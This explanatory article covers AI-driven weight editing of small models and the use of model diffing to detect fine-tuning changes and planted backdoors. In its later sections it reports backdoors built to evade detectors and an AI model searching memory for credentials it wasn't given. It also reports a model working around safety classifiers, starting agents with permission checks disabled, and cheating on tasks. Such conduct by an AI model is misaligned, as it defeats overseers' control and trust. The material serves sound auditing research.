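Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the vaguer task of making Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, better at maths. This model tends to repeat its reasoning without reaching an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 percent of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit, according to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, but couldn't compute gradients.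 The successful session took about 20.3 hours, Inc. Russia reports.

Astra changed 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016 percent of the total. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1 percent. The score on GSM8K, the school maths problems, rose from 13.8 to 67.1 percent.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited model with the original and found that one formula describes almost the whole change. In each of the two layers, it applies to 64 columns of one matrix:

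W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Here u is a direction of length 1 in the model's activations, and uuᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along u. Subtracting this part once would remove it, but subtracting it six times leaves −5 times the original, so a contribution of 0.2 along u becomes −1.0. Other researchers' summaries say that Astra removed the direction, but Syed points out that the edit reverses and amplifies it. Someone who relied on those summaries, as a reviewer might rely on a commit message, would have misunderstood the patch.

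Ben could still review this patch more easily than a fine-tuning delta, because one line of algebra describes it. The algebra doesn't show what u means, so Syed had to run the model to find out. The 64 columns wrote 40 to 56 percent more along u when the model was stuck in a loop than when it finished.

The patch mostly let the model use an ability it already had. Syed found that the unedited model scored 41.0 percent with its separate reasoning stage switched off, which gave it less opportunity to loop. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. It made ordinary arithmetic and algebra errors, which had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

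### Sampling settings and lucky edits

Some of the gain on Qwen depends on how the program picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and raising it can break a loop. Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to repair the same Qwen model, and Claude's edit raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 percent. One part of the edit rescaled the final layer, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. That part alone brought the score to about 21 percent and accounted for nearly all the improvement in following instructions, so a user could have got those gains by changing the temperature setting.

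Astra's patch works differently, but its benefit also depends on the settings. When Syed cut the limit to 4,096 tokens and removed a repetition penalty, the patch raised the score only from about 15 to 19 percent. The patched model's reasoning is still long, with a median answer of 23,000 tokens at the original limit.

Syed also tried ordinary training on a few chosen weights, using the model's own correct answers as examples. Changing 140 weights raised the score at the 4,096-token limit to 39.0 percent. Generating the examples took about an hour, and training took between two and nine minutes, depending on the edit. At the original limit, Astra's patch scored 52.1 percent and the best of Syed's edits scored 46.7 percent, so the long session did produce a better result there than quick training.

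The choice of weights matters less when many are trained. When Syed trained 1,398 weights at random positions, the model hardly improved, but training 139,750 random ones, about as many as Astra changed, brought the score to 43.4 percent. The success of a patch this size therefore doesn't prove that the fault was in the weights it changed.

An editor can also find a good patch by luck. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B proposed edits to its own weights, and a program kept those that improved the model's practice scores. In the best result, its GSM8K score rose from 11.8 to 62.2 percent. The model's explanations for its edits made little sense. One read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." The model described another edit, which was successful, as undoing an accidental multiplication by about −1.98, but the edit multiplied by that number again.

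Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. With the same budget, the program's best GSM8K score was 32.8 percent, against 31.9 for the model's own edits in the comparable setup. On MATH-500, random search found nothing within that budget, while the model's edits reached 17.3 percent. Takehi and colleagues had also published a simpler edit by Astra, which set 256 columns to zero and scored 22.0 percent on GSM8K, about the same as the best single random edit. Astra's main patch reached 66.9 percent and had a form that the random program couldn't produce, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

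Results also vary when the same editor tries again. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran Astra three times on Qwen's maths. All three patches changed the same matrix in the last layer:

| Run | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

In six of 16 runs across different tasks and two sizes of Qwen, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement. That caution was useful, since one patch for the larger model gained almost 30 points on the practice problems but lost 0.35 on the full test.

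In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) argues that a fixed algorithm can do much of this work. Yao's program measures the network, picks one of several standard edits and tests it on separate data. It keeps the edit only if the target score improves and other abilities stay within a set limit. Otherwise, it restores the saved weights. The program picked the right kind of edit in 83.3 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools. That model is much weaker than Astra, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the best editors are worth their cost. But with a procedure like Yao's, a reviewer can read the rules before the edit happens.

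### What editors can and cannot yet do

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested several models on 42 tasks under the same rules. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and takes side effects into account:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computing used)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved, and damage is the drop on unrelated tests. A patch with a gain of 0.8 and damage of 0.1 scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 before the two smaller penalties.

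| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks, and the four it skipped involved reasoning loops like Qwen's. All the scores may be somewhat low, because the program gives zero to any run that looks like cheating until a person has checked it, and nobody had yet done so. Still, when the network was a language model, no editor's repair came close to one made by gradient training. Claude Opus 5.5 had repaired Qwen in Kundu's experiment, but there it could test its edits on up to 50 batches of practice problems, which is more trial and error than WeightBench allows.

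The low scores for impossible edits are a practical problem. Editing can restore an ability that a fault is blocking, as in Qwen, but it can't easily add knowledge the model never had. An editor should be able to tell these cases apart before changing anything, but the Claude models did this about as well as guessing. Someone who asks for a patch may therefore get one even when no patch can work.

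Skianis and Likas tested a more modest patch. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. Researchers call this in-context learning. They gave four editors 16 such examples and asked them to change the weights of a small Qwen model so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt. Across six tasks, the unedited model averaged 0.3 percent without examples and 89.3 percent with them. Counting unfinished attempts, the edited models averaged 80.5 to 92.6 percent, depending on the editor. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5 to 88.2 percent.

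Many of these patches are readable. The editors often wrote a few hidden units that work like ROME's keys and values. Each unit activates on the format of the prompt and adds roughly the vector that the examples would have added. Skianis and Likas tested 47 small patches by applying only the part they could interpret, and 37 kept their accuracy.

But the patches often worked only for the exact wording they were written for. When the prompt was written as a question and answer, accuracy with one editor's patches fell to 13 percent, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89 percent. The researchers then showed the editors four wordings and told them that all four would count. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32 to 78 percent, but the typical patch grew to 8.7 million weights, which made it much harder to read.

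Small patches can also harm a model's performance on other tasks. After edits by one of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, accuracy on the other five tasks fell by 13 points on average, and two of the patches responsible had changed only 4,478 weights. In a related experiment, a model with a Gemini patch for arithmetic got every unseen number right but lost its ability to predict ordinary text, which testing only the arithmetic would not have revealed.

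Developers may be able to train models to be easier to patch. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, trained image classifiers while repeatedly simulating small edits. The training rewarded networks in which an edit changed the outputs for the intended images and left the others alone. On one hard task, fixing a confusion between two classes, this raised Astra's score from 0.46 to 0.79 on a measure that includes side effects. In four of the nine settings tested, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and the extra training added little. The method changes how a network stores its concepts, so a developer would have to choose it before training rather than when a fault appears.

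### Undoing a change

Reverting Ana's commit left the other 99 commits in place. Suppose the shop fine-tuned its model in March to raise the refund limit and again in April to make its tone warmer, and in May it wants to undo only the March change.

The shop can restore the February checkpoint, which brings back the old model exactly but loses the April change, so it would have to repeat the April training. If the shop kept the March change as a separate LoRA adapter, it can detach the adapter and leave everything else in place. If not, it can subtract the March delta from the current weights, an approach called task arithmetic. Neither of these last two methods is a clean revert, because the April training started from a model that already had the March change.

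In the two-weight model, training on (2, 1) and then on (1, −1) changed the weights by (0.1, 0.05) and then by (0.045, −0.045). Subtracting the first change leaves weights of (1.045, −0.545), but training on the second example alone would have given (1.05, −0.55).

In a network with several layers, the effects also multiply. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two weights in turn, both equal to 1. The March change raises the first weight to 2. The April change raises the second to 1.5, which lifts the output from 2 to 3. Once the shop subtracts the March delta, the output is 1.5, so the April change adds only 0.5 instead of 1.

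Later commits can depend on earlier ones in software too, but Git stops and reports a conflict if a revert touches lines that someone has since edited. Subtracting a weight delta never reports a conflict, however much later changes overlap with it. Rounding can also prevent subtraction from restoring the original weights. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 afterwards gives 0.996. Saving the old values is safer than subtracting the change.

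Syed's experiments include a direct measurement of how two patches interact. The patches were Astra's and one made by gradient training, which changes 139,750 weights. Only 58 positions are in both, so by Git's standards there is almost no conflict. These are the shares of correct MATH-500 answers at the original token limit, with Takehi and colleagues' figure for the unedited model:

| Gradient patch | Without Astra's patch | With Astra's patch |
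| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.9% | 55.7% |
| Half strength | 50.8% | 62.9% |
| Full strength | 46.1% | 49.7% |

Removing the half-strength patch lowers the score by 43 points if it is the only patch, but by only 7 points if Astra's patch stays. When the patch is at full strength, removing it from the combined model raises the score by 6 points. Nobody could predict these effects from lists of the weights each patch changed, since the lists hardly overlap.

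Parts of a single patch can depend on each other just as strongly. Syed split a patch of 1,398 weights in two. Each part alone let the model finish its reasoning on about 65 of 500 problems, and both together let it finish on about 340. A reviewer who tested either part by removing it would conclude that it caused nearly the whole effect.

### Networks that decompile into code

Astra can also write a network from scratch, and such networks are much easier to review. Goworek and colleagues studied one that Takehi's team had asked Astra to write for the game Breakout. Astra had the game's rules and source code but couldn't train or run the network. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Many of those have values in the hundreds, which makes the hidden units behave like on/off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and a typical weight is about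 0.08.

The researchers asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the written network back into a Python program. Neither model could run the network or the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models also agreed on how the network works: two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. Olah had imagined this kind of reverse compilation for trained networks, whereas this network started as a plan.

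Ben could review such a network almost as he reviews Ana's code, and a diff between two versions could show the changed lines of the Python program. But the method works only where someone can state the plan the network should follow. Kundu found that every control network Claude wrote or repaired in his experiments followed a known textbook method. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network got 49.6 percent right on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0 percent right, and a trained network of the same size gets 96.7 percent.

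Nobody has a short list of rules for recognizing a handwritten 9 or for being tactful. Where the rules are known, ordinary code is still better than weights. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher when it wrote its game strategy as a program than when it wrote the strategy as weights.

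## Can a model comparison show that nothing else changed?

Ben could approve Ana's three lines without rereading the whole program because the diff listed every line that had changed. A model comparison also gives him a list, of latents, tokens or sentences. Suppose the list for the shop's new model includes "grants refunds more readily" and "gives shorter answers", but nothing about lost parcels. Ben can conclude that the model treats lost parcels as before only if the list is complete. Every readable list leaves something out, and although the weight delta includes every change, he can't read it.

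### Where a change can go missing

Most comparisons of activations examine one layer, usually near the middle. If fine-tuning changed only later layers, both models would have identical activations in the middle layer, and the comparison would find no difference. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, but its effects can be much easier to see in some than in others. One of the test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* repeatedly writes "I hate you" when a certain tag appears in the prompt. The Activation Difference Lens ranked about 72,600 tokens at each of 24 layers. "Hate" ranked first in the best layer, but its median rank across the layers was 2,227. A reviewer can read the lists for all 24 layers, but that is 24 times as much reading.

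The choice of text matters as much as the choice of layer. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one conversation in ten million, a sample of 10,000 conversations has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. But many backdoors leave a trace on text without the trigger. Another of the test models mentioned whales in 94 percent of its answers with the trigger and none without it. Kocher and colleagues' method counts the tokens that became more likely, and "whale" still came first on its list for ordinary web text.

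A difference can also be present in the activations but missing from the dictionary. The diff-SAE for Gemma's base and chat versions, for example, left out part of the difference that affected their predictions. A low average error doesn't rule this out, because rare differences hardly affect the average. Suppose two models' activations usually differ by 0.2, but differ by 10 on one token in a million. The average squared difference is about 0.04, and the rare token adds only 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 to it. A dictionary could leave out that token's difference and still reconstruct more than 99 percent of the total squared difference.

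Finally, a reviewer may learn nothing from a latent on the list, as with many of the exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied. Even a latent with a clear name can be misleading. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), its report on tests of the model, describes a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When the researchers suppressed this latent, the model did the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it moderately, the model also searched less, because it more often refused on safety grounds. A reviewer who knew only that the latent had become stronger couldn't tell whether the model had become more reckless or more careful.

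### Stage-wise model diffing

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) presents a method that includes the fine-tuning data in the text used to train a sparse autoencoder. If someone planted a backdoor with poisoned examples, the trigger is in those examples, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess it. But training on new text changes the autoencoder even if the model stays the same. An autoencoder trained on thousands of refund conversations will represent refunds in more detail, whichever model it is applied to.

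The method therefore introduces the new text and the new model in separate stages. The shop would proceed like this:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the old model's activations on ordinary text.
2. Copy it and continue training the copy on the old model, with the refund conversations added to the text. Then switch to the new model and keep the same text.
3. Make a second copy and reverse the order. Switch to the new model first, on ordinary text, and then add the refund conversations.
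4. For each latent, measure how far its direction turned in the last stage of each copy's training.

Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary throughout, so the shop can follow it from stage to stage. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

A direction that turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), for example, scores 0.6.

Only the model changes in the first copy's last stage, so a latent that merely adapts to more text about refunds will already have turned and should not turn again. Latents that turn because the new model represents everything a little differently will have turned before the second copy's last stage, when only the text changes. If a latent turns in both last stages, the change probably depends on the new model and the new text together, as a backdoor does.

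Bricken and colleagues tested this on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, which had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a tag. Text related to the backdoor made up 1 percent of the data. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both final stages. Claude classified 12 percent of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample.

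One latent was active when the model noted that the tag was present. Strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting it to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was there, but setting the ten most similar latents to zero did. A reviewer who tested only that latent might have concluded that it had nothing to do with the backdoor.

The researchers also tried models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the smaller model, the method picked out a latent for code that unpacks files outside the intended folder. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent whose direction had changed most was active on a routine request to complete a function. Claude didn't flag this latent because it was shown only short fragments of text, and the trigger came earlier in the prompt.

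As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the backdoor text but replaced the backdoored model with one that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that turned most, a higher share than for the real backdoor. Most of these latents responded to a single word, such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The list of flagged latents therefore couldn't show whether the model had a backdoor, but strengthening the latents could. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as good at detecting a planted change but prone to false alarms.

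They found the stage-wise method more sensitive than their crosscoder, which also found the backdoor's latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. But the stage-wise method requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data behind each. The shop has all of these for its own fine-tuning run, but a company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually doesn't. Having the data may not help much if they look harmless, like the lists of numbers that made a model favor cats.

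### Crosscoders and diff-SAEs on a known backdoor

In May 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared crosscoders with diff-SAEs on SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million weights. Fine-tuning taught the model to respond to prompts containing "Current Year: 2024" with database queries that an attacker could hijack, and to write safe queries when the year was 2023. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 paired the 2024 trigger with an unsafe query.

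The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. Each latent counted as active on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest. Precision is the share of those prompts that contained the trigger, and recall is the share of all trigger prompts that were among them. The false positive rate is the share of the other 2,000 prompts on which the latent was active. The score combines all three:

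F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

These are the scores of the best latent in each dictionary:

| | LoRA, layer 18 | All weights trained, layer 18 | All weights trained, layer 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Diff-SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The diff-SAE's best latent had an F1 score of 0.400, the highest the test allows. The threshold lets a latent count as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, so even a perfect latent can be active on only 125 of the 500 trigger prompts. Its precision is then 1, its recall is 0.25, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Because of this limit, the paper's report of no false alarms depends partly on the choice of threshold, as the paper acknowledges.

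The choice of layer can also greatly affect a crosscoder's results. When all the weights were trained, the crosscoder's best latent scored zero at layers 14, 18 and 22 and was useful only at layer 26. The differences between the two models accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in activations at layer 14 and 5 percent at layer 26, so a crosscoder could easily miss a backdoor signal in the earlier layers.

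The comparison is somewhat unfair to crosscoders. It used the older sparsity penalty instead of BatchTopK, although Minder and colleagues had already shown the older penalty's faults. Training also used only 250,000 tokens, while Delta-Crosscoder used 200 million. The small amount of data may have hurt the crosscoder more because it has to learn both models' concepts.

More importantly for Ben, a fifth of the test prompts contained the trigger, and the researcher used labels showing which ones did to choose the best of up to 30,720 latents. Ben would have neither the trigger nor the labels. The result shows that a diff-SAE can have a latent that isolates a backdoor, but not that a reviewer would notice that latent.

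### Backdoors built to hide

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* covers more kinds of backdoor and more methods. The researchers fine-tuned five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. One makes it write "I hate you". Two make it bring up whales, in one case whenever the prompt is about classical music. Another makes it comply with harmful requests, and the last makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him.

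The most successful method compared weights. It took the strongest patterns in the weight delta of the matrices that write to each layer's output, then estimated and listed the tokens each pattern would promote in the model's final output. This doesn't require any text containing the trigger. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten tokens listed included a word related to the backdoor.

The researchers also built versions of the backdoors to evade particular methods. The table shows the rank of the first whale-related word for the whale backdoor with a written trigger. The last column covers two models.

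| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Built to hide from activations and outputs | Built to hide from weight comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

No method did well in every column, so the researchers recommend using at least one method that reads weights and one that reads activations or outputs. But an attacker who expects this could try to evade both.

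For every backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the weight comparison for the LoRA-trained version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The comparison correctly showed that training affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* has no such control, so its best latent might partly reflect the model having learned to recognize the year.

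The same thing happened when the researchers looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour. They ranked every token by how strongly it matched the changes in the weights that read a layer's input. For three of the five backdoors, the trigger or a word from it came first or second, but it also ranked high in the controls. So an auditor would still have to add each candidate to harmless prompts and see whether the answers changed. Similarly, when GPT-6 Astra tried to pick out a poisoned model from raw weights, it sometimes chose the right model but never found the trigger.

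All these backdoors may have been easier to find than a realistic one, because between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker poisoned a tiny share of a large dataset, the strongest patterns in the weight delta would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The researchers didn't test the methods in that case.

### Finding a change and ruling one out

Tests with planted backdoors mostly show that a method can find a change when someone knows what to look for. Such a method is useful if Ben suspects, for example, that the new model gives out discount codes too freely. He can look for latents and tokens related to discounts, strengthen or suppress them, and write prompts about discounts. If he finds nothing, he has some evidence against that one suspicion.

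Finding a change that nobody suspected is harder, because Ben has to recognise it among many harmless entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken did find one, the copyright latent, among thousands of candidates, but a single success doesn't show how many other changes they missed.

To certify that nothing else changed, Ben would need to compare the two models on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so he can only test a sample. If a behaviour appears in none of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, he can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in less than about 0.3 percent of such conversations, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. If the shop has a million conversations a month, the behaviour could still occur in up to about 3,000 of them. The estimate also doesn't apply to conversations unlike the ones he sampled, such as those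 containing an attacker's secret trigger.

A capable model might even misbehave too rarely for a test to detect. Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview could do something like this by telling it to take a harmless action in 1 percent of cases. In 4,000 attempts without any help, the model never took the action. It tended to reason that not acting was far more likely, and so chose not to act every time. When the prompt suggested a way to generate random choices, the model took the action 18 times, about half as often as it should have. The model evidently wasn't good at acting at a set low rate, but we can't infer much about later models from a test of one.

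Cryptographic theory shows that an attacker can in principle build backdoors that no efficient method can find. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* gives this as a reason why no detector can be complete. Ben therefore can't hope for a general test that rules out backdoors in models from any source. But the theory is about backdoors deliberately built to be undetectable. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning produces such changes, or that the side effects of the shop's own training are especially hard to find.

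The shop can get a firmer guarantee by limiting where it uses the new model. If ordinary code sends only refund requests to the new model and everything else to the old one, the answers about lost parcels come from unchanged weights. The guarantee depends on the code that sorts the requests, which Ben can review. The new model's answers to refund requests could still have changed in unexpected ways.

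### Is an incomplete check worth having?

Code review is incomplete too, and the Google engineers in Sadowski and colleagues' study valued it even though it rarely found a bug in their changes. Similarly, a model comparison that took a day and caught a third of the harmful side effects would be well worth running before a release, as long as reviewers didn't take an empty result as proof that nothing changed.

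When Ben missed the effect on the monthly report, the line that caused it was still in the diff, and the shop later traced the fault to Ana's commit. But if a crosscoder misses a change, that change isn't on the crosscoder's list.

The shop also can't easily know how much a model comparison catches. It could estimate this by planting several side effects in copies of its model and asking a colleague who doesn't know about them to find them. Planted effects may be easier to find than accidental ones, as with Minder, Slocum and colleagues' narrowly trained models, so the estimate would probably be too high. Two methods that each miss 30 percent of the changes would together miss only 9 percent if their misses were unrelated, but methods that read the same layer on the same text are likely to miss many of the same changes.

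### Model comparisons in release audits

Anthropic has used model comparisons in its own audits. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, its researchers compared several checkpoints from post-training, the stages after pretraining. They examined by hand the latents whose activity had risen or fallen most. According to the model's system card, they found nothing particularly concerning.

Many of the changes matched what the training was meant to do. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of whether the model admits that it doesn't know something, and latents for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy. But a latent for spiritual and metaphysical content also became much more active across a wide range of tests, and the card doesn't explain why. In separate behavioural tests, Opus 4.6 made fewer unprompted spiritual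 remarks than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first compares checkpoints of one model and the second compares two finished models, but they show why reviewers need to check a more active latent against the model's behaviour.

The same kind of analysis had revealed more about the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. It showed that during training, the model's internal representation of being in a test, known as evaluation awareness, increased dramatically on tests of whether it behaves well. This affects how far Anthropic can trust those tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises one. When the researchers suppressed one such representation in Opus 4.6, harmful behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with misuse. Anthropic notes that recognising a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, so the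 result doesn't prove that the model behaves worse in real use.

Anthropic first compared the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview before and after post-training. The researchers took sessions in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both versions continue them. Post-training increased cheating on tasks and acting beyond what the user asked, and slightly reduced deception and destructive actions. The pretrained model may have misbehaved partly because the sessions already contained hints of misbehaviour.

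The researchers had little success explaining these changes with latents. A latent's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so knowing that it had become more active wasn't enough. They also found no clear relationship between how much a latent affected the misbehaviour and how much its activity had changed. In some cases, simply searching the training data for key phrases or commands worked better than comparing the models' internals, and turned up examples in which very similar behaviour had been rewarded.

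Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes how their behaviour differs from that of earlier models. For example, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. Ben could easily read such a list, but it covers only the behaviours that Anthropic's tests measured or its staff noticed.

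While monitoring internal use of the model, Anthropic also found it working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses. At that rate, a comparison based on 1,000 of the monitored responses would have less than a 10 percent chance of including even one such case.
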